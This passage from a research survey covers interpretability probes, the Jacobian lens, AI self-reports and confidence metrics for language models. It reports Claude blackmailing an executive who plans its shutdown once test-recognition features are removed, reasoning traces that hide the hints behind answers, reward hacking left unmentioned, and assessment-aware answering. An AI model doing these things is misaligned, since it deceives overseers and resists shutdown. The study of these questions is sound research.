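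Villuri and colleagues raise a further doubt about experiments in which models write their own answers. They asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, then predicted which were correct from ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete. With the 4B model and correctness labels from two stronger models, these features scored .947, compared with .818 for a hidden-state probe. The text features did well because the models tended to fail by writing fragments. Crude keyword-based labels made the probe look better than it was because they partly measured the same surface features.

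This experiment used logic material rather than the factual questions of the earlier studies, where length or completeness seems less likely to separate answers such as "BMW" and "Volvo Buses". Still, it shows that researchers need to compare a probe's success in free generation with what a careful reader could get from the text.

### When a readable state is also a used one

Even a probe that beats every such baseline may have learned something other than the property it is named for. In the logic task, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises and left only the conclusion, which makes it impossible to check validity. A probe still scored .817, against .962 with the premises. Much of the apparent validity signal therefore reflected how plausible the conclusion sounded. The difference was clearest when the false conclusion used the same words as the true one but swapped the roles of two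 things. In those cases, the probe scored .915 with the premises and .592 without them.

As with the probes for test recognition, the probe's success does not show whether the model uses the information. The margin determines the answer by definition, at least when the choice is between YES and NO, but a pattern at layer 18 might not affect the answer because later layers could fail to use it. Similarly, a probe that found two opposed tendencies in the hidden states would not show that both were influencing the reply. Testing whether the model uses a pattern requires changing the pattern and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Villuri and colleagues did not do this.

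Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made such changes inside several Claude models. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in a hidden state affects the model's final layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and token position t, and the derivative measures how changing it affects the last layer's state at the same or a later position t′. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the state tends to make the model produce, now or later. Unlike an ordinary probe, the lens needs no labelled examples.

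Claude answers 8 when asked to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. It might appear there without influencing the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without influencing it. To test it, the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the hidden states for the "ant" component and left the rest alone, and the answer changed to 6.

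They repeated this with 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate step. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect in earlier layers than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model first identified the animal ("spider") and then used it to find the number ("8"). This counts against the alternative explanation that the pattern for "spider" already contains part of the pattern for "8", so that swapping one also swaps the other.

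The same kind of experiment tested whether recognising a test affects behaviour. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still processing the prompt, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13. Recognising the test was therefore one cause of the good behaviour, though the model still did not attempt blackmail in more than nine runs out of ten.

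The swaps also give an example of a state that is readable but unused. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude passages whose language was obvious but never named, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states. Claude then said a Spanish passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked only to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so reading the lens alone could not have shown which answers depended on it.

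A word's absence from the lens is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept. The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its readouts make no sense to the researchers. It also misses information that the model is clearly using. Claude can continue a text with fixed-width lines and break each line at about the right column, which requires some record of the line's length. While it did this, almost no numbers appeared in the lens, and changing the number patterns did not move the line breaks. When Claude was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared, and changing their patterns changed the answer.

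## Asking a model about itself

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude about the length of a line, the question changed what the model was computing. This is a problem for using self-reports (a model's statements about its own states, traits or reasoning) as measurements, because asking for a report can change what it is meant to measure.

A more basic problem is that a model's self-report can be plausible, or even accurate, without being based on the internal state it describes.

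### Reports without introspection

A user might ask a model, during a long conversation about gardening, whether it is enjoying itself, and the model might answer, "Yes, I've found this really interesting." Imitation is enough to explain this reply, because the model learned to write from text by people, and people nearly always say yes when a friendly companion asks them this. Shanahan's *Simulacra as conscious exotica* discusses the view that such systems are simulacra of human behaviour and that their conversation amounts to role play. On that view, the answer fits the character the model is playing, regardless of what is happening inside the model.

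Companies also train their models to talk about themselves in particular ways. When someone asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026 whether it was conscious, it answered no and added that it had no "'self' behind the screen". A denial like this can come from training as much as a claim to be conscious can, so it is no better as evidence.

The model could also infer its answer from the conversation. If its earlier replies were long and full of follow-up questions, any reader could fairly describe them as "interested". Such a report may be accurate, and may even rise and fall with the state it describes, but it isn't introspection because it relies on evidence available to everyone.

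Finally, the question may suggest the answer. *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (Martorell, 2026) lists several such findings. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers depend on the order and labelling of the options. Salecha and colleagues found that models give more socially desirable answers when they can infer that they are being assessed. Tagliabue and Dung gave models a welfare questionnaire and found that the responses changed when they reworded the items but kept the same meaning.

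All of these processes make a report more likely when the state is absent, which lowers the report's likelihood ratio. An evaluator can control for some of them by rewording a question, or by showing the conversation to a different model and checking whether it gives the same description. Imitation is much harder to rule out, because nobody can easily remove human self-description from the training data without changing the model in other ways.

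### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch examined how imitation affects evidence of sentience, the capacity to have feelings. Their example was LaMDA, a Google chatbot whose accounts of its own feelings made news in 2022. In the part of their essay that YFile (2023) reproduces, they point out that LaMDA's training data contain a great deal of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable. A model trained to continue human text will therefore tend to produce descriptions that meet people's everyday criteria for believing them. Andrews and Birch call this gaming, and it doesn't require the model to intend to deceive, or to intend anything at all.

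Animals such as mice do not raise the same difficulty, because they have not learned what humans find persuasive. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch says that when a mouse behaves as if it were sentient, the best explanation is that it is.

A model's claim to have feelings is not necessarily more convincing when it is unprompted. Andrews and Birch imagine a model that keeps returning to its own feelings even when the user has asked for advertising copy. In a passage quoted by LSE (2023), they argue that a system that feels nothing could still try to persuade users of its sentience, because doing so could serve many objectives.

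The argument removes a piece of evidence for the state but does not show that the state is absent. It applies beyond sentience to any construct whose outward signs people have written about at length, including doubt and inner conflict. It is weaker where the training data cannot contain the right answer. For example, no human text records whether a particular model is about to get the date of a treaty wrong. A model that reports this accurately has not simply copied what a person would say, though it may be relying on a general rule about obscure treaties.

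### People misreport themselves too

A common reply is that human self-reports are unreliable as well. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which psychologists manipulated something that influenced people's behaviour and then asked them about it. In the best-known case, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair about four times as often as the leftmost, but they explained their choice by the quality of the fabric, and none mentioned the position of the pair.

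People also sometimes failed to report a state itself, not only its cause. In one experiment, participants agreed to take a series of painful electric shocks a second time. Some had been given a good reason for this and others a poor one. Those with the poor reason learned faster and showed a weaker skin response, as if the shocks now hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. Nisbett and Wilson also asked other researchers for unpublished correlations between what participants said and what they did. Three still had the data, and all three correlations were close to zero.

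Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a response by applying a theory about what would normally cause it, rather than by looking back at the process that produced it. These explanations are correct when the real cause is also a plausible one. The shoppers gave the wrong reason because the position of a stocking is not a plausible reason to like it.

A model's fluent and confident explanation of its behavior is therefore weak evidence that it has access to the cause. A correct explanation is also weak evidence if a bystander would have guessed the same. Researchers can use the same method on models by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it.

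When someone reports a headache, others believe it partly because they share that person's biology, and because people in pain behave in ways they did not learn from descriptions of pain. Neither reason applies to a language model, so human failures at introspection do not show that a model's reports deserve as much trust as a person's. They also do not show that models cannot introspect, since they are evidence about humans.

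The human evidence is also less settled than its fame suggests. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the 1977 paper's legacy mixed and found no experimental programme that continued its work. They asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, and asked for their reasons. Most people did not notice the switch, and many justified a choice they had not made. Wilson himself conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking case misidentify what introspection is supposed to be about. A shopper could be wrong about why she chose the last pair and still know which pair she prefers.

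### Comparing ratings with hidden states

According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, conversation alone cannot distinguish introspection from confabulation. If so, a model's self-report has to be compared with something else. That paper inserts a known concept into the model's hidden states and asks the model about it. Martorell instead tried to measure states that arise on their own in ordinary conversation.

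The first version of his study, from March 2026, had encouraging results. Small models rated their own happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness from 0 to 9. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, these ratings had rank correlations of .40 to .76 with probe readings of the same states. A later, larger version, *Don't Ask*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The two versions used different probes, conversations and statistics, so the reversal should not be attributed to any single change.

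*Don't Ask* used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each held 100 conversations of ten turns with a simulated user, on subjects such as planning a move or baking sourdough. After every turn, the software copied the conversation and added one question to the copy, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?" The original conversation continued without the question, so the model's input never included its earlier ratings.

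Models tend to print the same few digits again and again. The study therefore calculated an expected rating from the token probabilities:

r = Σᵢ i · p(i), for i = 0, …, 9

In one conversation, an 8-billion-parameter model answered 5, but its expected rating was 5.29. The method recovers differences that the printed digit doesn't show, but the main results therefore can't be obtained from the model's text alone.

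For the comparison, the study built a probe for each state. It had the model answer neutral questions under opposite instructions, such as to be happy and to be sad, and took the direction in the hidden states that separated the two sets of answers. To check the probes, the study steered the model, pushing its hidden states along these directions while it was writing. A second model then picked which of two replies sounded, for example, happier or more interested. It picked the reply steered that way in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and the state.

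The average results for the eight models were as follows.

| | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating from turn 1 to turn 10 (points) | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.46 | +0.30 |
| Change in probe reading from turn 1 to turn 10 (SD) | −0.63 | −0.51 | −0.33 | +0.64 |
| Association of rating with probe before the question | .11 | .02 | .03 | .03 |
| Association of rating with probe after the question | .33 | .27 | .09 | .09 |
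| Shift in probe reading after a question about the state (SD) | −2.81 | −5.27 | −1.10 | +2.96 |
| Shift in probe reading after a question about length (SD) | −2.85 | −5.23 | −1.44 | +2.74 |

SD stands for standard deviation. Each association is how many SDs the rating changes when the probe reading changes by one SD, after removing the general trend over the conversation.

Over ten turns, the models rated themselves as happier, more interested and more focused, while the probe readings moved the other way. With the trend removed, probe readings from the reply just before the question still explained only 1.0% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, across all combinations of model and state. Readings taken after the question, at the token where the answer begins, explained 8.4%.

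The last two rows of the table help to explain the difference. They compare the probe reading at the token where the answer begins with the reading at the token where the model's next ordinary reply begins in the undisturbed conversation. The question moved the reading by between one and five standard deviations. A question about how long the last reply had been moved it by nearly the same amount in the same direction, so the subject of the question is not the main cause. The main cause may be the format, since both questions require a bare digit and the ordinary reply is conversational.

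The question leaves the hidden states of earlier tokens unchanged, so the model could in principle draw on them when it produces the rating. *Don't Ask* tested this by steering. Steering over the whole text moved the wellbeing rating by 2.1 points on average and the others by about one point. The effect went in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state, so the ratings do depend on something inside the model. But when the steering of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model stopped before the question, the rating barely changed for three of the four states, even though the probe reading over the previous reply had moved by at least nine standard deviations. Steering that began with the question had most or all of the effect of steering the whole text.

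A change in a rating after steering is not always specific to the state that the researcher meant to change. In this model, the probe's direction moved the ratings for three states more than any of 20 random directions did, but 7 of the 20 moved the wellbeing rating more than the probe's direction did.

Wording the question in the past tense, such as asking how happy the model had felt while writing its last reply, hardly helped. The association between the model's answer and the earlier state still did not exceed .11 for any of the four states.

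The ratings were not very specific to the model either. A model's ratings of itself were associated with its ratings of how "the assistant" seemed in the conversation (.31 to .44) and how the user seemed (.27 to .38). For focus, the association with the user ratings was stronger than the one with the assistant ratings. One would expect this if the model were partly rating the mood of the conversation, as in the gardening example.

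One possible objection is that the probes may pick up the emotion expressed in the text rather than a state of the model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) describes representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in a conversation. Martorell accepts this, but answers that a rating is a poor measure if it does not even track the emotion expressed in the model's last reply. The probe reading taken after the question may also partly reflect the number the model is about to print, because the same computation produces both.

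Within this range of sizes, the link between ratings and the earlier state was no stronger in larger models. It is not known whether it would be stronger in the largest commercial models. According to *Don't Ask*, Anthropic's system card of June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compared numerical reports of sentiment with emotion probes and found moderate correlations at most. Those probe readings were also taken only after the question, when *Don't Ask* suggests agreement should be better. When a welfare interviewer asks a model how it has been feeling, the question is about the model's state before it was asked, so a correlation with readings taken afterwards does not validate the answer.

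### Explanations and reasoning traces

A model can also output an explanation of why it gave an answer. Many current models generate a reasoning trace, which is working written out before the answer, and readers easily take it for a record of how the model reached the answer. Nisbett and Wilson's method applies almost directly here.

The evaluator asks a question, adds a hint that points to a particular option, and selects the cases where the model switches to that option. The hint probably caused most of these switches. The evaluator then counts how many of the reasoning traces from these cases mention the hint.

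Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) did an early version of this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one condition, they reordered the answer options in the prompt's worked examples so that the correct one was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose A for new questions too and wrote plausible arguments for it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36% across 13 reasoning tasks. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias, and the rest gave other reasons, as the shoppers did when they talked about fabric.

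Those models had little training in reasoning at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic repeated the test on models trained to do so. The hints included a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where following a planted clue to a wrong answer earned reward. The models learned to exploit the clue in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. These models are from early 2025, and the rates could be quite different in later ones.

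A low rate shows that traces leave out causes, but the steps they do contain may still have affected the answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a trace, unlike a rating of happiness, can be part of the calculation as well as a report of it. If a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down intermediate results, a correct answer depends on those results. A hint that names an option requires no such working, so the model can use it without mentioning it. The tests are therefore probably better evidence about easy shortcuts than about long calculations.

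A high rate would also need careful interpretation, because the hint is visible in the prompt and a model might mention it, as any reader could, without having detected its influence. A useful control is to check the cases where the model saw the hint but kept its original answer. If it claims to have used the hint as often in these cases as when it changed its answer, the claim gives no information about whether the hint caused the change.

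### Training a model to report better

In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) agree that the self-reports of existing models are spurious, often because they reflect what a human would say. They propose training a model on many questions about itself whose answers the developers can check, while avoiding training that pushes it towards particular answers about contested states. If the model gets better at these questions by developing something like introspection, the ability might carry over to questions that nobody can check, such as whether it is in distress. They would then check whether its reports agree across contexts and between similar models, whether they stay the same under pressure, and whether evidence from the model's internals supports them.

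The first half of the plan has some support. Martorell reports that Plunkett and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models could accurately state how much weight their decisions gave to different attributes, so models can learn to quantify some of the factors that drive their choices.

The main objection is that training on questions with known answers may not make a model's other self-reports more reliable. Training rewards correct answers, however the model arrives at them. Suppose developers train a model to predict whether it will get geography questions right. It might learn to monitor its recall, or it might just learn that it often gets questions about rivers wrong. Either would raise its score, but only monitoring its recall would give any reason to trust its reports about a new kind of state, such as distress. If it had learned only the rule about rivers, it would answer questions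 about distress by falling back on what people say, and its improved record on the checkable questions would make that answer look more credible.

Perez and Long would reply that such shortcuts are harder to sustain across a sufficiently wide range of questions. This is reasonable, since a general ability is simpler than a separate rule for every topic. But the questions that matter most may also be the least like the ones in training. Developers could try to train on those questions too, using probes to supply the missing answers, for example by rewarding the model when its rating of its own distress matches a probe's reading. The ratings would then match the probe because of the training, and developers would need some other measurement to find out whether either was right.

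## Measuring self-monitoring through stated confidence

Perez and Long want to start by asking a model questions about itself that developers can check, such as whether it has just answered correctly. An evaluator can ask a model thousands of factual questions, have it rate its confidence in each answer, and compare the ratings with an answer key. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), is an early example of this approach, which has become the best-developed way to measure metacognition in language models.

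Confidence ratings can be well calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. Cacioli's Model A is perfectly calibrated but has no metacognitive sensitivity, because it states 90% confidence in every answer. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the reverse case, a participant who states 100% for every correct answer and 99% for every wrong one. Anyone who knew this habit could sort the answers perfectly, but taking the 99% ratings at face value would mean trusting wrong answers. If 60 of 100 answers were correct, the average gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 40 percentage points.

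### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and rates its confidence in each answer as high or low.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 45 | 10 |
| Low confidence | 15 | 30 |

Psychologists call the answer a type-1 judgement and the confidence rating a type-2 judgement. The type-2 hit rate H is the share of correct answers that received high confidence, here 45/60 = 0.75. The type-2 false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers that received high confidence, here 10/40 = 0.25.

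The most common summary is AUROC2, the AUC of the ratings for separating correct answers from wrong ones. Ties count half, so with only two levels of confidence it reduces to

AUROC2 = (1 + H − F) / 2 = 0.75

Another summary, type-2 d′, converts the two rates into standard deviations:

type-2 d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.674 − (−0.674) ≈ 1.35

Here z converts a share of cases into the point on a standard normal curve below which that share falls. The formula assumes that confidence is normally distributed for both correct and wrong answers, with the same standard deviation. If so, this model would have an AUROC2 of about .83 on a finer scale, which would avoid many of the ties that the two-level scale produces.

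Calibration depends on what probabilities "high" and "low" stand for, but none of these figures do. If "high" means 90% and "low" means 50%, the model is overconfident, because it is right on only 82% of its high-confidence answers and 33% of its low-confidence ones. Its expected calibration error is then 0.12. Relabelling the two levels as 82% and 33% makes the calibration perfect and leaves H and F unchanged. An evaluator with an answer key can therefore correct poor calibration afterwards, but cannot raise AUROC2 with any relabelling that keeps the order of the ratings.

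### Dividing out task skill

A model that is better at a task will usually also look better at monitoring itself. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, explains why. Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion. On this theory, each sentence produces a single number x, the internal evidence. Negative sentences produce values from one normal distribution and positive sentences from another, higher one, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" when x is above some criterion. Its skill is the distance between the two means:

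d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR)

HR is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, and FAR is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The formula resembles the one for type-2 d′, but these rates measure how the model classifies the sentences, not how confident it is in its answers.

The further x lies from the criterion, the more likely the answer is to be right, so this distance can serve as confidence. How well it separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the observer's skill, d′. If two observers have neutral criteria and use all the evidence, one with a d′ of 1 would have an AUROC2 of about .66, and one with a d′ of 3 would have about .90. Judged by AUROC2 alone, the second would seem to monitor itself better, although both do so as well as their evidence allows.

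Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the value of d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the evaluator actually saw. Dividing it by the real d′ gives a measure of metacognitive efficiency:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means they use only some of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gets more information after answering.

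Servajean and Servajean gave three models three tasks, each with two possible answers, and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the other two.

| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
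|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative: d′ | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.27 |
| AUROC2 | .87 | .80 | .85 |
| M-ratio | .86 | .69 | .90 |
| Speech or writing: d′ | 2.31 | 2.52 | 2.30 |
| AUROC2 | .73 | .63 | .67 |
| M-ratio | .87 | .65 | .77 |
| Missing "the": d′ | 2.84 | 1.26 | 1.24 |
| AUROC2 | .77 | .57 | .55 |
| M-ratio | .83 | .71 | .69 |

GPT-5's AUROC2 fell from .87 in the first task to .73 in the second, but its M-ratio hardly changed, so the drop does not show that it monitored itself less efficiently. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders, since DeepSeek in the first task had a higher AUROC2 than Mistral in the second but a lower M-ratio. Skill at the task is probably not the only reason for these differences in AUROC2. Outside the first task, the models used less of the five-point confidence scale, and Mistral used almost only two points. This creates ties, which pull AUROC2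 towards .5.

All nine ratios are below 1 by a clear margin. Servajean and Servajean acknowledge recent evidence that the M-ratio still depends partly on skill and on a general tendency to give high ratings, so it reduces the influence of these factors but doesn't remove it. They make no claim about whether the models really monitor themselves.

### Open-ended answers

The M-ratio only suits tasks with two kinds of stimulus and a choice between two responses. A question about the year of a treaty has neither, because the model can name any year and there is no trial on which the right response is to detect nothing. Relabeling the answers as "correct" and "wrong" and treating these as the two stimuli doesn't solve the problem. As Cacioli explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, d′ and meta-d′ then both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so the ratio ends up near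 1 regardless of how well the model monitors itself. In his data, ratios computed this way followed the relative spread of confidence for correct and wrong answers almost perfectly (a rank correlation of .95), which means they were measuring a failure of the equal-width assumption.

He therefore replaced the M-ratio, which earlier versions of his paper had used, with a measure from information theory:

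efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H(correctness) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the rating, and I is how much of that uncertainty the rating removes. In the worked example above, the result is about 0.19, so the ratings remove about 19% of the uncertainty. The formula does not assume normal distributions or require a two-way choice, but it does not remove the influence of task skill the way the M-ratio is meant to.

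Cacioli applied it to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which can't be computed from the text alone. On trivia questions at a temperature of 1, confidence removed between 15% (for Gemma 2) and 30% (for the base version of Llama 3) of the uncertainty about whether an answer was correct. Discarding the less confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0% for the Llama model and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Science and technology was the weakest subject for every model, a difference that a single overall score can hide.

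Earlier versions of the study also reported a perfect inverse relation between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was. Cacioli withdrew this result after finding that the automatic scorer had missed correct answers inside longer sentences. Manual checks showed that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With corrected labels, the perfect inverse relation disappeared, and one model fell from first to third of the four in efficiency. Scoring errors can distort any measure of this kind, because marking a correct answer wrong turns justified confidence into a false alarm. This may affect models that write longer answers more than others.

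### The scale affects the rating

Models also overuse certain numbers when they state their confidence, a weakness that token probabilities don't share. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 on general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 in 68% of cases and was right in only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

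Dai and Wang then changed the rating scale but kept the same questions. With a range of 60 to 100, the models' ratings clustered near the top, and their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well. With an unusual range of 3 to 38, most ratings were still multiples of five, and up to 21% fell clearly outside the permitted range. A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better than 0 to 100 for all seven models in that comparison. For example, GPT-5.2's efficiency ratio rose from .92 to .95.

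These ratios are less reliable than those of Servajean and Servajean. Dai and Wang's formulas for d′ and meta-d′ both use the shares of correct and wrong answers above a confidence threshold, so it is unclear how far the ratio corrects for task skill. Their thresholds of 0.9 and 0.95 also coincide with some of the ratings the models give most often, which could make the results sensitive to small shifts. The clustering of ratings does not depend on these formulas or thresholds. A rating of 95 partly reflects a tendency to write "95", so an evaluator should check how often each number occurs before computing anything from the ratings.

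### Recent commercial models, and training

Asking a yes-or-no question avoids the problem of favourite numbers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked whether they knew the answers. The rates in the two middle columns below are calculated from their published figures.

| | Correct | Claimed to know when right | Claimed to know when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
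|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude have nearly the same sensitivity, although GPT-5.2 claims to know far more often. Gemini's claims agreed with its performance on 91% of questions, the highest of the three, but claiming to know every answer would have raised its agreement to 93%. A claim to know adds little information when the model is usually right anyway. GPT-5.2 is correct on 85% of questions overall, 88% of those it claims to know, and 54% of those it says it doesn't know.

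These models date from late 2025, and later ones may do better, though improvement is not guaranteed. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites Sha and colleagues, who found that long reasoning traces made models more accurate but worse at assessing their own answers. It also cites Cash and colleagues, who found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence based on how they had just performed.

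Park and colleagues also trained five small open models to report more accurately whether they knew an answer. They made many copies of each model, added random noise to each copy's parameters, and scored every copy on both kinds of question. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and another if its yes or no matched whether the answer was correct. They then moved the model's parameters towards those of the copies that had scored well and repeated the process. Rewarding only the match would have encouraged a model to answer wrongly on purpose and deny knowing the answer.

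Type-2 d′ ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 afterwards. This measure does not adjust for task skill, and some models also became much more accurate. But the smallest Qwen model improved from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 43% to 42%, so greater skill cannot explain its gain. The training also carried over to an unseen prompt that told the models to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the choice between answering and declining matched its knowledge in 78% of cases, up from 60%.

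### Stated ratings against token probabilities

Most users can ask a commercial model for a confidence rating but cannot see its token probabilities, so it matters whether the two measure the same thing. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared them on multiple-choice questions with four models that do not write out reasoning first. Token probabilities separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of .62 to .80, depending on the model and dataset. Stated ratings had an AUROC of .51 to .68, whether the scale used words or numbers.

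In a later step, Kumaran showed each model its answer and asked whether to give it to a user or to say "I don't know" instead. The model had rated its confidence without knowing that this choice would follow. Ratings on the verbal scale predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness in every case, by .05 to .26 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of eight cases.

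Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses a readiness to stand by an answer. If the ratings were only estimates of correctness, they could still predict the model's choice better than they predict correctness, provided the model withheld any answer rated below some level. To test this explanation, he removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the later choice, but its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones fell almost to chance. Four reasoning models showed a similar difference between predicting the choice and predicting correctness.

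On this evidence, a stated rating may fairly report a model's disposition even where it is a poor guide to the truth. An evaluator who scores the rating only against the answer key would miss this. A user who reads "95% confident" as the probability of being right would rely too much on the rating as a guide to the truth.

### Does a good score show self-monitoring?

High sensitivity does not show whether a model is monitoring its own recall or, as in the treaty example, reacting to cues in the question such as an obscure topic.

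Part of the signal seems to come from such cues. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared models' confidence with the fame of each question's subject and with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. Models typically rated their confidence at 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Claude's ratings correlated about equally with fame (.38) and knowledge (.39), while GPT-4o's correlated more with fame (.31) than with knowledge (.21). Among obscure subjects, differences in fame no longer predicted confidence, but knowing the fact still did, with a correlation of .13 (about 2% of the variation). The paper calls this weak but genuine introspective access. That is a strong reading of such a small effect, which other features of the questions might also explain.

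A more direct test holds difficulty constant. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) counted how many of three other models had solved each problem and compared only problems with the same count. Stated confidence still separated correct from incorrect attempts, with an average AUROC of .74 across four models and nine benchmarks, so difficulty for other models does not explain the whole result. The control is coarse, though, because it sorts problems into only four levels, and problems at the same level could still differ in ways a careful reader would notice. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out that methods that estimate difficulty from a population need answers from many solvers.

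Park and colleagues used invented facts to try to rule out the possibility that a model judges what it knows by how familiar a question looks. They taught a small model the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then trained it to say whether it knew the answers to ordinary trivia questions. Its type-2 d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised on them. Familiarity from the original training data cannot explain this rise. But the model had seen only half of the fictional questions during fine-tuning, so it might have recognised a question's wording without checking whether it could recall the answer.

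Even a test that ruled out every such cue would leave another explanation open. In signal detection theory, the evidence x determines both the answer and the confidence. If the two kinds of stimulus are equally common and x is measured from the midpoint between them, the probability that the answer is right is

P(correct | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d′ |x|))

With d′ = 2, evidence of 0.1 gives a probability of 55%, and evidence of 1.5 gives 95%. An observer that reported these probabilities would be perfectly calibrated and have an M-ratio of 1. Yet its evidence is first-order, meaning it concerns the stimulus, so the observer doesn't need to represent its own state.

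In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed models images and asked, for example, which of two patches had the higher contrast. They measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the two answer tokens. To hold difficulty fixed, they kept the contrast the same and varied details such as the visual noise. The models were still correct more often when the score difference was larger.

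They also tested a more distinctive prediction, that confidence should rise on correct trials and fall on wrong ones as the contrast becomes clearer. This is because an observer with strong evidence errs only when noise pushes x just past the criterion. Qwen 2.5 7B showed this pattern in all three of its visual tasks. In more complex visual reasoning, the score difference still predicted correctness after accounting for the problem's difficulty, but the full pattern no longer appeared. The visual results suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. They fit the first-order account well, since confidence is measured by the same score difference that decides the answer.

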